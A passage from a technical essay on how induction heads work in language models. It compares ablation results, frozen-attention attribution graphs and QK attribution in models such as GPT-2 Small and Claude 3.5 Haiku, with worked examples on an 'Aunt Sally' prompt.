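Saldaña Ulloa also removed the MLP from the layer that contained the top induction head. Positive numbers here mean that the model got worse at completing repeated sequences:

| Model | Without the top induction head | Without the MLP in the same layer | Head effect clearly above random heads? |
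|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | No |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | No |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | No |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | Yes |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | No |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | No |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | Yes |

The MLP mattered more than the induction head in five of the eight models. Saldaña Ulloa concludes that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but does not conclude that attention matters more than MLPs. However, the head mattered more in all three models where its effect clearly exceeded that of random heads, and removing the MLP from Pythia-410M improved the score.

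An entire MLP is also a much larger part of a layer than one head, so random heads are not a suitable baseline for it. Removing an MLP might damage the model in general without affecting the match or the copy in particular. The results give a reason to look for MLPs in the induction circuit of a real language model, but they don't show what the MLPs do there. The experiments by Redwood and by Singh and colleagues can't show this either, because their models had no MLPs.

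### Learning the match and the copy separately

The division into a match path and a copy path has stronger support. Singh and colleagues tested it by "clamping" parts of the circuit, fixing them at ideal values throughout training so that the model had to learn only the rest. Normally the model guessed between the two labels in the sequence for a long time and then improved suddenly, a transition that lasted about 200,000 training steps. When they clamped the whole match path, the model learned to copy smoothly, without a plateau.

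When Singh and colleagues supplied the copy instead, learning plateaued briefly and then improved quickly over about 50,000 steps, which suggested that the query–key match has more than one part. Supplying the previous-token head's work as well made learning smoother. They concluded that the sudden improvement in normal training happens because the previous-token head, the query–key match and the copy have to develop together.

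They also found that adding image classes slowed learning of the query–key match but not the copy, while adding labels slowed learning of the copy but not the match. We would have little reason to expect this if the two paths were only a convenient description of one process.

The second result also makes the copy path look less trivial than its description suggests. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that ordinary transformers fail at a simple copying task when the vocabulary is large. They attribute this failure to the output layer, which has to produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary from a much smaller vector. They add an output component that points to an earlier position and copies the token there. Models with this component relied on fewer induction heads, as one would expect if it took over some of the copying.

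### The same circuit in diffusion models

Masked diffusion models, a quite different kind of language model, provide another test. They start with hidden tokens and fill them in using the visible text on both sides, rather than generating text from left to right. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small models of this kind without MLPs and tested them on repeated random tokens.

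Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally was" and later has "Aunt", a hidden token and "was". Every hidden position contains the same mask token, so the models use the neighboring tokens to find the match. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes "Aunt" into the hidden position and a next-token head writes "was". The same heads do this at "Sally", and induction heads in the second layer match the two positions and copy "Sally". This works whether the visible copy comes earlier or later in the text.

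Both branches contribute to induction in the two-layer models. Repetition improved the log probability of the correct token by 3.5 to 3.9 nats. Removing the main previous-token head reduced this gain by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and removing the main next-token head reduced it by 1.6 to 2.1. Catruna and Radoi also built prompts in which the left neighbor supported one answer and the right neighbor another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, but when one of the heads was removed, they favored the answer that the other head supported.

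To see what drives the match, Catruna and Radoi split each induction head's attention score into terms, each pairing one query-side component with one key-side component. In the previous-token branch, the largest term compares the two shifted tokens, which record what comes before the hidden position and before the candidate. In the next-token branch, it compares the tokens that follow those positions. Across all the induction heads they selected, this matching term added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other term stayed below 2.4. Because softmax is exponential, adding 2.7 to a position's score multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 15, and adding 8.3 multiplies it by about 4,000.

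The query in these models depends on an earlier head, so the circuit uses Q-composition as well as K-composition. An ordinary left-to-right model can instead read the current token directly. Both kinds of model compare neighboring tokens, so that comparison seems more basic to induction than the particular wiring in the two-head account.

Other details agree with the results from left-to-right models. Each model had four or five main induction heads, and weaker first-layer heads attended two positions away. The induction score was 2.28 nats with one matching neighbor on each side and 4.29 with two. Copying was also imperfect, with a representative induction head boosting the attended token more than any other token in the vocabulary only about one time in five.

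### What the answer key can require

A correct explanation of the "Sally" prompt must still include both the match on "Aunt" and the copying of "Sally". Matching on several tokens can't help much here, because "visiting" comes before the first "Aunt" and a comma before the second, so the model has to find "Sally" mainly by matching on "Aunt".

The key shouldn't require one previous-token head and one induction head. An explanation that attributes the matching to six heads may be more accurate than one that names two, and removing a single head is a poor way to check either. In large models, other kinds of copying may also compensate. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models without their token-level induction heads paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

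The two-head account doesn't establish what role MLPs play, so it gives no reason to reject an explanation of a large model that traces part of the match through MLP features. Determining whether the model uses those features would require intervening on them.

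## What remains of induction when attention is frozen

Attribution graphs contain induction's copy path but not its match path because of how the method computes edges. The five-token prompt from earlier ("Aunt", "Sally", "was", "sad", "Aunt") is small enough to show exactly what the graph omits.

### How the method computes an edge

Ameisen and colleagues find the weight of an edge by taking a derivative, which measures how much the target would change if the source became slightly more active. They compute it with a backward pass, which starts at the target and works back through the model. A stop-gradient makes the derivative treat a quantity as a constant. The quantity keeps the value the model computed for it, but the derivative ignores whatever produced that value.

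The method applies stop-gradients to three kinds of quantity:

- **Attention patterns.** Every weight $A_{qk}$ keeps the value it had on the prompt.
- **Normalization denominators.** Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its size. This divisor also keeps its value.
- **MLP outputs.** The derivative doesn't pass through any MLP. Transcoder features stand in for the MLPs as nodes, so an influence that passes through an MLP appears as a chain of edges.

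Only linear steps remain. Suppose a source feature *s* at position *k* has activation $a_s$ and writes the vector $d_s^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, and a target feature *t* at position *q* reads along the vector $e_t$. The edge weight is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top\, J^{\blacktriangledown}_{(k,\ell)\to(q,\ell_t)}\, d_s^{\ell}$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the two features. The sum is there because a feature of a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the Jacobian with stop-gradients, a matrix that describes how a small change in the residual stream at one position and layer affects the residual stream at another. It adds up every path between the two:

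$$J^{\blacktriangledown} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \pi_n \cdots \pi_2\, \pi_1, \qquad \pi_i = I \;\text{ or }\; A_{q'k'}\, W_O W_V$$

Each step either leaves the vector at its position, multiplying it by the identity matrix *I*, or moves it from position *k'* to position *q'* through an attention head. One backward pass sums all these paths without listing them and gives the edges from every earlier node into the target, so the method needs one pass per target.

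The query and key matrices appear nowhere in these formulas. They helped determine the numbers $A_{q'k'}$, but the formulas take those numbers as given.

### Why the edges have to be linear

Ameisen and colleagues froze attention so that the edges into a feature would add up exactly, which makes attribution well defined. According to Hanna and colleagues, early methods removed each active feature in turn and reran the model each time, and the faster methods that replaced them gave less accurate estimates. Freezing attention gives the exact direct effect of one feature on another and saves a great deal of computing.

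Without frozen attention, it would be hard to divide the credit at all. In the five-token example, the match score of 4 comes from "Aunt" in the query and "Aunt" in the key, and removing either one removes all 4. If each word receives credit for what its removal costs, the credits add up to 8. (QK attribution, a later method, avoids this by crediting pairs of features.)

Softmax adds a second difficulty. The induction head adds 5 times its attention weight to the logit of "Sally", so the derivative of that logit with respect to the match score is

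$$\frac{\partial\,(5A_{52})}{\partial s_{52}} = 5A_{52}(1-A_{52}) \approx 0.32$$

Multiplying this by the score of 4 would credit the match with about 1.3, but losing the match lowers the logit by 3.66. With a score of 12, the credit would fall to about 0.0015, although losing the match would now lower the logit by 4. The more firmly a head attends to one position, the less credit an ordinary derivative assigns to the match that caused that attention. Simply removing the stop-gradient from the attention pattern would therefore not fix the graph.

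### Values survive, queries and keys don't

When attention is frozen, the graph still includes everything that reaches a head through its values, so V-composition survives in full. For example, if one head moves a name to a new position and a second head moves it on from there, both steps appear in the Jacobian, each scaled by its attention weight. K-composition and Q-composition disappear because they act only by changing the attention pattern.

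Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea of freezing attention for models with one attention layer. They imagine running the model twice and reusing the first run's attention patterns in the second. In the second run, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of the tokens.

In a one-layer model, freezing attention separates two independent calculations, because the QK and OV circuits both read the original token vectors and neither depends on the other's output. With two layers, they are no longer independent. The previous-token head uses its OV circuit to copy "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", and the induction head's QK circuit reads the copy. When attention is frozen, that copy can no longer affect where the induction head attends.

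A frozen-attention graph also omits the matching step in the GPT-2 version of induction, because the duplicate-token head acts through the induction head's query. The graph includes the copying of "Sally" in both versions but has no edge that distinguishes them.

### The five-token prompt with frozen attention

The edge from "Sally" to the "Sally" logit is 4.66, the whole amount that the induction head adds to that logit.

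The first "Aunt" has two possible routes to the same logit. The induction head attends to it with a weight of about 0.02, but copies "Aunt" from there, which adds nothing to "Sally". The other route goes through the previous-token head, which carries "Aunt" to position 2 with a weight of 1. The induction head then attends to position 2 with a weight of 0.93, but its values ignore the shifted token. The edge is

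$$E_{\text{Aunt} \to \text{Sally}} = \underbrace{0.02 \times 0}_{\text{straight to the last position}} + \underbrace{1 \times 0.93 \times 0}_{\text{through the shifted token}} = 0$$

The last "Aunt" also has an edge of 0, so neither of the two words whose match selected "Sally" receives any credit for it.

Changing one word at a time shows how this omission affects predictions. In the table, the frozen column uses the attention pattern from the original prompt, and in the last column the circuit computes a new one.

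| Change to the prompt | "Sally" logit with frozen attention | "Sally" logit in the full circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| "Ruth" replaces "Sally" | 0 | 0 |
| "happy" replaces "sad" | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| "Aunt" replaces "was" | 4.66 | 2.43 |
| "Uncle" replaces the first "Aunt" | 4.66 | 1.00 |
| "Uncle" replaces the last "Aunt" | 4.66 | 1.00 |

The frozen calculation is exact for the first three rows, where the attention pattern stays the same. In the fourth row, "sad" also follows an "Aunt", so it gets half of the attention that "Sally" had. In the last two rows nothing matches, and every weight is 0.2.

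The error is large. If the vocabulary consisted of "Aunt", "Uncle", "Sally", "was" and "sad", replacing the first "Aunt" with "Uncle" would lower the probability of "Sally" from 96 to 20 percent. With attention frozen, the probability would stay at 96 percent.

The frozen prediction that replacing the first "Aunt" with "Uncle" makes no difference would be correct for a one-layer copying head that attends from "Aunt" to any earlier first name. On the original prompt, such a head could have the same attention weights as the induction head, and therefore the same edges. So the frozen graph of an induction head is also a correct graph of a head that doesn't perform induction.

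### The previous-token head has no route to the answer

Attention heads are not nodes in these graphs. In a model without MLPs, the previous-token head appears only as a step in some paths, and every path through it to the "Sally" logit contributes 0.

A larger model may have an MLP feature at "Sally" that activates because the preceding word was "Aunt". The graph then has a node for this feature and a strong edge into it from the first "Aunt". But if later heads use the feature only in their keys, no edge leads from it towards the answer.

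Pruning is likely to remove such a node. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. With *M* for the resulting matrix, the influence of nodes on one another along paths of any length is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and, by default, keeps those that account for roughly 80 percent of that influence. A feature node with no path to the output has an influence of 0 and ranks last. Keeping more nodes wouldn't help much, since the feature has no path to the output even in the full graph.

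The acronym prompt from earlier may contain a real example of an influence that frozen attention hides. In the graph for "DAG", the word "National" had very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word contributes mainly by changing attention patterns.

Features of this kind can still appear if they also have an effect through values. In a pruned graph of the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found many edges between the first "Aunt" and "Sally", most of which connected an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt". Their graph used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders. These edges show that Claude 3.5 Haiku records the preceding word, but not that where a later head attended depended on that record.

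### The "Aunt Sally" graph

Ameisen and colleagues published a graph of this prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, as an example of what their method misses. The graph has direct edges from features for the token "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit, but nothing in it explains how these edges came about.

They remark that this could be seen as "a kind of regression", because earlier methods had explained why an induction head attends to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first paper, later wrote that the direct edge is "not a useful explanation of the model's computation".

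The word "regression" fits the treatment of induction but not the method as a whole. Elhage and colleagues used the weights of small models without MLPs to identify the match that determines where an induction head attends, and nobody had explained an output of a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku in that way. The attribution graph works on a far larger model and separates features that represent the name in the prompt from features that promote it as the next word. It also includes the MLP layers, but it doesn't show the match because attention is frozen.

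### The case for freezing

Ameisen and colleagues describe freezing attention as a standard way to divide the problem in two. Researchers first explain the output given the attention patterns, then explain the patterns. On this view, the graph is the first half of an explanation, and studying QK circuits can supply the second, as it did in the work of Elhage and colleagues.

This is a good defense if someone does the second half. Elhage and colleagues did both halves in 2021, expanding the logits into paths and then expanding the attention scores in the same way. The graphs of March 2025 contain only the first expansion. For induction, the missing half includes everything that distinguishes an induction head from other heads that copy. The division also splits the explanation of the previous-token head, because its copying belongs to the first half but matters only in the second.

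The graph includes only the copying part of induction, but it represents that part well. In the five-token example, the copy path is exact, and replacing "Sally" with "Ruth" has precisely the effect that the edges imply. Copying is also the part of induction that the two-head account described best in Redwood's causal scrubbing tests.

There is also the practical argument that many behaviors don't depend on an interesting choice of where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on such cases. In their acronym example, the main question is how the model turns "Digital" into a "D" in the right place, and the graph shows this even though it doesn't show why a head attended to "Digital". But they also report many cases in which frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless", including the multiple-choice question about the Second World War. They selected their case studies,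 so we can't use them to tell how common either situation is.

The usual quality scores for a graph can't show when a mechanism depends mainly on attention. The completeness and replacement scores that Ameisen and colleagues use measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. The five-token model has no MLPs and therefore no error nodes, so its graph would get a perfect score even though the match is missing. A researcher will notice the gap in a familiar mechanism like induction, but might mistake a short, tidy graph of an unfamiliar one for a complete explanation.

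### Incomplete or false

The edge of 4.66 correctly describes what happened on the prompt. Given where the head attended, "Sally" contributed that much to its own logit. The edge of 0 from the first "Aunt" is also correct, if it means that nothing from "Aunt" reached the "Sally" logit through the values. Read this way, the graph is accurate but incomplete.

It becomes false if someone takes the 0 to mean that the first "Aunt" didn't matter, or uses the graph to predict what would happen without that word. The mistake is easy to make because the edges add up. The whole 4.66 comes from "Sally", so there is no remainder to suggest that another cause is missing, whereas an error node at least marks where an explanation stops.

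With attention frozen, the model gives the right output on the original prompt but the wrong response to even a tiny change in the match score. In the five-token circuit, small increases in the match score raise the "Sally" logit by 0.32 per unit, but with frozen attention the logit doesn't change. Ameisen and colleagues compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. This comparison is too generous for induction, because a first-order Taylor approximation would also have the right slope at that point.

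Freezing normalization causes the same omission, though it matters less for induction. A feature that makes the residual stream larger reduces the effect of everything else in it, and freezing the normalization denominator hides this. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why perturbations in their replacement model often have effects of the wrong size, even when the direction is about right.

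### Interventions that expose the gap

An intervention can reveal the missing match only if the model recomputes its attention patterns afterwards. The simplest such test is to replace the first "Aunt" with "Uncle" and run the whole model again. Suppressing either the "Aunt" features at that position or the features at "Sally" that record the preceding word should have a similar effect.

The standard tests of attribution graphs don't meet this condition. In their perturbation experiments, Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns at their values from the original run. If they suppressed the first "Aunt" in the five-token model this way, the "Sally" logit would stay at 4.66, and the result would seem to confirm that the edge is 0.

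They acknowledge that with frozen attention, experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm the direct edges, because the edge and the experiment measure the same linear effect. For some choices of layer, confirmation is certain. The experiments can still test indirect effects. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will weaken B almost by definition, but the effect on C in the real model could differ from the prediction.

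A broader test has the same limitation. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the replacement model and the original model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. Neither model could change where it attended, so the test provides evidence about the transcoders but not about the match path.

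Some interventions do not reveal the gap even when attention is free to change. Suppressing the "Sally" features in the five-token circuit removes the copied name but leaves the attention pattern unchanged, because the keys depend only on the token shifted from the previous position. Frozen and unfrozen runs therefore agree, and both confirm the copy path.

Kamath and colleagues ran a test that does expose it. They chose heads that carried much of the influence from "Sally" to the end of the prompt. At "Sally", they scaled features for the name of an aunt or uncle, but only inside these heads' QK circuits. This didn't alter what the heads would copy from "Sally", so a frozen graph would imply no change. When they scaled the features far enough negatively, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped performing induction and predicted generic names for aunts.

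This is strong evidence that features on the key side helped select "Sally" in a large model. However, the intervention had to cover roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, probably because other heads start attending to "Sally" when the first ones stop. Freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads cut the number needed by more than half. Frozen attention is useful here as an experimental control because it prevents the rest of the model from compensating.

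Researchers can run the same intervention once with frozen attention patterns and once with free ones. The difference between the two results is the part of the effect that depends on changes in attention. For the "Uncle" replacement, the logit changes by 0 with frozen patterns and by −3.66 with free ones, so the entire effect comes from changes in attention. In a real model, both numbers will often differ from 0, because the same feature can contribute to keys and values.

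Comparing with a second graph is an easier check. On the "Uncle" prompt, the edge from "Sally" to its logit would be 1.00 instead of 4.66. The comparison shows that the first word affected the copying, although neither graph has an edge that explains how.

### The same limit in newer graphs

Researchers have continued to freeze attention when applying attribution graphs to other questions and kinds of model. Hanna and colleagues note that the circuits their library finds often miss features relevant to attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the library's graph interface, describes the same trade-off, in which freezing attention makes the direct effects exact but leaves out the effects that features have on attention patterns.

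Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extend the method to Gemma 3 4B, which takes both images and text. Their edge formula uses the same Jacobian, with a stop-gradient on the attention softmax. They discuss several limitations, including the difficulty of interpreting visual features and the computation needed to obtain them, but not frozen attention. Readers of these graphs would have to infer this limitation from the formula.

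In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trace circuits in FLUX.1, which generates an image from a written prompt by removing noise in several steps. In the layers they study, text and image positions have separate MLPs and exchange information only through attention, so every edge from a word to a part of the image depends on at least one frozen attention pattern. They write that their graphs show where information flows through attention, but "not why the model attends there".

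This limits what one can conclude from the main finding about timing. Across 20 target features, text supplied 89.9 percent of the attribution at the first of four steps and 5.4 percent at the last. The graphs show this shift from text to image, but they can't explain any part of it that comes from changes in where the model attends.

The interventions by Mazur and colleagues are less restricted than the graphs, because most of the model runs normally while selected features are changed. Suppressing text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 percent of images, but suppressing them during the last two removed it from none. These results include any effect the features have on later attention patterns. They support the conclusion that the text features matter early, but they don't show that the routes in the graph account for the whole effect.

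## Explaining the match by pairs of query and key features

QK attribution explains why a head attended to a position by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. In the five-token prompt, the whole score between the last "Aunt" and "Sally" comes from a single pair, "the current token is Aunt" at the query and "the preceding token was Aunt" at the key. A frozen-attention graph leaves out this match.

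Kamath and colleagues added QK attribution to attribution graphs in July 2025 and tried it on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. They found a two-stage induction circuit, as the textbook account predicts, but the features that matched were more about names and relatives than about the word "Aunt".

### Multiplying out the score

A sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at each position as a sum of active features, a constant bias and an error, which is whatever the autoencoder missed. For a query position *q* and a key position *k*,

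$$x_q = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j v_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

where $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are feature activations at the two positions and the *v*'s are the features' directions. Substituting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i a'_j\, v_i^\top W_{QK} v_j \;+\; \sum_i a_i\, v_i^\top W_{QK} b \;+\; \sum_j a'_j\, b^\top W_{QK} v_j \;+\; b^\top W_{QK} b \;+\; (\text{terms with } \varepsilon)$$

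The terms add up exactly to the score, and researchers can sort them by size and examine the largest. The same expansion separated K-composition from Q-composition earlier, but here it uses features instead of whole token vectors.

Each pair's contribution depends on the two features' activations, which vary with the prompt, and on the product $v_i^\top W_{QK} v_j$, which is the same for every prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats this product as a potential, which a researcher can compute from the weights for any pair of features without running the model. Even a large potential has no effect on a prompt where either feature is inactive.

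The bias terms differ in their effect on the attention pattern. A query feature multiplied by the key-side bias adds the same amount at every key position (leaving aside normalization and rotary embeddings), so softmax cancels it. The query-side bias multiplied by a key feature adds different amounts at different positions, so it makes the head favor some positions over others whatever the current token is.

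Unlike a frozen graph, QK attribution can also distinguish an induction head from a head that attends from "Aunt" to any earlier first name. The two heads would have different lists of feature pairs, because the second head's attention score would come from the query feature "the current token is Aunt" and the key feature "this is a first name".

A method counts the match twice if it credits the query and the key separately. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by dividing the gradient by two. QK attribution assigns the credit to the pair, so it doesn't divide the 4 in the five-token example between the two "Aunt" features.

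### An earlier feature-level circuit in GPT-2 Small

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already used the same expansion on induction in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They first froze attention in GPT-2 Small and traced an output through values and transcoders. Then they split the attention scores that mattered into feature pairs and traced those features back in the same way.

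Their example was "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", a feature that promotes single capital letters activated and raised the probability of "M". In the copy path, one "M" feature at the first "M" supplied 35 percent of this feature's activation, and seven related features supplied another 33 percent. Most of this contribution came through a single induction head in layer 5 (counting from 0).

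The largest contributions to that head's attention score came from a "Web" feature at the query paired with a feature for "the preceding token was Web" at the key. The key-side features came mainly through a layer 2 head that attends to the previous token, and the layer 2 head's attention depended on features that carry information about position.

This is the textbook circuit, recovered feature by feature from output to input. It also shows K-composition in GPT-2, where Olsson and colleagues saw signs of the Q-composition version, so a model may well have both. But the evidence comes only from attributions on one chosen sentence, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are specific to particular inputs and might not generalize.

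### Assigning an edge to heads

A large model has many attention heads, and a list of feature pairs is useful only for those that carried something important. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate head loadings, which give the share of a graph edge that each head carries. For a source feature *s* at position *k* and a target feature *t* at position *q* in the next layer, the loading of head *h* is

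$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\, \left(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{qk}$$

The attention weight $A^h_{qk}$ is still a constant here. The loading shows which heads' weights need explaining, and QK attribution explains the scores that produce those weights.

The formula works only when the two features are one layer apart. In a transcoder graph, an edge can span many layers, and the information can pass through a chain of heads. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer, so at each layer the information can go through any one of them or bypass them all. Over five layers there are 13⁵, or 371,293, possible routes, not counting the different positions the information might pass through. One backward pass can add up all the routes, but finding how much each head contributed would require splitting that sum back into its parts.

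Kamath and colleagues tried three ways of shortening the routes. One replaces attention layers with learned substitutes, and another puts sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention layer. They chose the third, which puts a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draws edges only between neighboring layers. Each route then contains at most one head, although several heads can still share an edge.

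The choice was practical, because with the other two methods errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph. But edges now pass through the model's own MLPs instead of through transcoders, so they are no longer linear and may be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt being studied.

Sometimes knowing which heads carry an edge explains most of the model's answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" feed into the features that lead to the answer, and Kamath and colleagues could not tell from those inputs why the results differed. The head loadings showed that one set of heads carried the edges for yellow and another set the edges for red. In the first set, a yellow feature at the query and banana features at the key raised the attention score, while a red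 feature lowered it. The second set did the reverse. Replacing yellow with red in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

The method also supplied the missing part of the explanation for the multiple-choice question about the Second World War. The heads that carried "B" to the answer attended by default to features that mark a correct answer, and did so more strongly when the prompt called for a choice among options. Kamath and colleagues could not trace how the model determined which answer was correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

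### "Aunt Sally" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A small set of heads carried the edges from the "Sally" features to the output. According to the QK attributions, these heads' scores combined a match with any name and a match with names of aunts or uncles.

Kamath and colleagues also found that a few heads carry almost all the strong edges that record at "Sally" that "Aunt" came just before it. These heads act before the induction heads and play the role of the previous-token head in the textbook circuit.

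The scores of these earlier heads came mainly from pairing "first name" features at "Sally" with "title before a name" features at "Aunt", which are also active on words like "Mr." The heads therefore did not seem to find "Aunt" by position alone. A head that used only this pair would attend from "Sally" to a title anywhere earlier in the text, unlike the textbook previous-token head. The attributions leave out positional information, however, so they can't show how much of the attention depended on distance. Kamath and colleagues expect distance to matter when a text contains several names with titles, since "Sally" should then attend to the nearest title.

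The earlier intervention on the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" tests the second kind of match. After the intervention, the model predicted generic names for aunts, so it evidently still represented that an aunt's name should come next but could no longer retrieve the specific name.

This result supports the claim that the key-side features matter, but it is weaker evidence that no other match contributed. The model's prediction changed as the features went negative, and a large enough negative contribution could outweigh a match on the word "Aunt" even if that match were intact.

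Head loadings show which heads carried the name on the original prompt, but not the later heads that can compensate for them. A head that attends to "Sally" only when other heads stop has a loading near zero on that prompt, because its attention weight there is near zero.

### Two matches in "Aunt Mary Sue"

A match on a particular token is easier to see in a second prompt, which has "Aunt Mary Sue" in place of "Aunt Sally" and breaks off after the second "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue".

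Here the attributions show a "Mary" feature at the query paired with a feature for "the token after Mary" at the key, as in the textbook account. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the query also pair with the same kind of feature at the key. Kamath and colleagues found no strong contributions from the cross terms, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle.

The missing cross terms show that the head makes two separate comparisons. Suppose that each match contributes 3 to the score:

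| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| **Query: "Mary"** | 3 | 0 |
| **Query: name of aunt or uncle** | 0 | 3 |

If the head combined both query features into one signal and both key features into another, every query feature would respond to every key feature, and the zeros in the table would become nonzero. Such a table has rank 1, meaning each row is a multiple of the others. The table above has rank 2, so the head needs at least two independent directions for these features alone.

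Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. They saw several other independent contributions. One pairs the query-side bias with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

The match on "Mary" probably explains why the head favors "Sue" over "Mary". The broader matches do little to distinguish the two, because both are names and both are part of an aunt's name. This is an inference from the attributions and the prompt, since the reported steering experiment concerns "Aunt Sally".

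### How much of the textbook match survives

The results fit the two-stage structure of the textbook account well. In GPT-2 Small and in both Haiku prompts, the key that selects the position depends on something other than that position's own token. On the "Sally" prompt, earlier heads carry the information that "Aunt" came before to "Sally", and where later heads attend depends on features at "Sally".

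The comparison itself survives less completely. The textbook head compares two tokens for identity. That describes "Web" and "Mary", but for "Sally" the two matches that Kamath and colleagues report are both broader. Three things make it hard to tell how far these replace the textbook match:

- The "Sally" prompt contains only one name. Attending to any name at all would find the right position, much as a one-layer model could with a skip-trigram. The prompt can't show what the heads would do with "Aunt Sally and cousin Ben".
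- Nothing else in the prompt marks Sally as an aunt, so a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle at "Sally" must depend on the preceding "Aunt". It may be a coarser version of the shifted token: still a record of what came before, but one that doesn't distinguish aunts from uncles.
- The labels describe roles on one prompt. Kamath and colleagues don't expect the heads to play only those roles in other texts.

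Replacing the first "Aunt" with "Uncle" would help to separate the two kinds of match. A head that requires identical tokens would no longer have a match directing it to "Sally", while a head that matches names of aunts or uncles would still have one. Some heads in this model seem to be of the second kind, since *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports induction heads that match "aunt" with "uncle".

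The broader matches can't fully explain induction in large models either. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens, where titles and family relations are no help. The model probably has several ways of finding the position and uses whichever the text supports. If so, explaining the "Sally" prompt only by the repeated word "Aunt" would be too simple, though it would be right about where the information comes from.

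### From a score to an attention weight

QK attribution explains an attention score, but what the head copies depends on the attention weights, which softmax computes from the scores. Because of the softmax, the size of a feature pair's contribution to a score does not reliably indicate its effect on the weight.

In the five-token example, the local gradient credits the match with only about 1.27 logits, although removing it costs 3.66. Edin and colleagues derive the general formula for this gradient. If $A_j$ is the attention weight on position *j*, and $g_j$ is how much the output *z* would change per unit of that weight, then

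$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

For "Sally", $g_j$ is 5 and every other $g_k$ is 0, which gives the same 0.32 per unit of score as before. The gradient is small because the other positions have almost no attention left to lose, which researchers call saturation.

In the formula, the gradient can also vanish when two positions share the attention and hold the same content, because $g_j - g_k$ is then 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, because when one score falls, softmax moves the weight to the other position and the output hardly changes. They found it in every model and input they examined.

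Induction is prone to this problem because names often recur in a text. In the same idealized circuit, with the prompt "Aunt", "Sally", "Aunt", "Sally", "Aunt", each "Sally" gets about 0.49 of the attention, and the "Sally" logit is 4.87. Removing one of the two matches lowers the logit by only 0.12, because attention shifts to the other "Sally". Removing both lowers it by 2.87.

Researchers have tried several corrections. *AtP\** (2024), a method for finding important components with little compute, recalculates the attention weights instead of using the gradient through softmax. The paper reports that ordinary gradients missed many important nodes, especially queries and keys, and that recalculating the weights for all queries and keys takes less compute than two runs of the model. In the five-token circuit, this method would give the correct 3.66, since everything after the softmax is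 linear. In the prompt with two Sallys, it would still give only 0.12 for each match.

Edin and colleagues approach the second problem by recomputing softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. This flattens the weights, so positions that received almost no attention count again and the differences between them no longer cancel. They chose the technique because it approximated the effect of removing several scores together, rather than deriving it from a theory.

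In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) send credit back separately through queries, keys and values, with a fixed share for each. They note that softmax is awkward to linearize because each output depends on all the scores and stays above zero even when every score is zero. Their approximation is stable, but it loses the main attraction of freezing attention, which was that the credits added up exactly. Its sensitivity term is also the local derivative, so for the five-token match it would again be 0.32 per unit of score.

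### Integrating along the way

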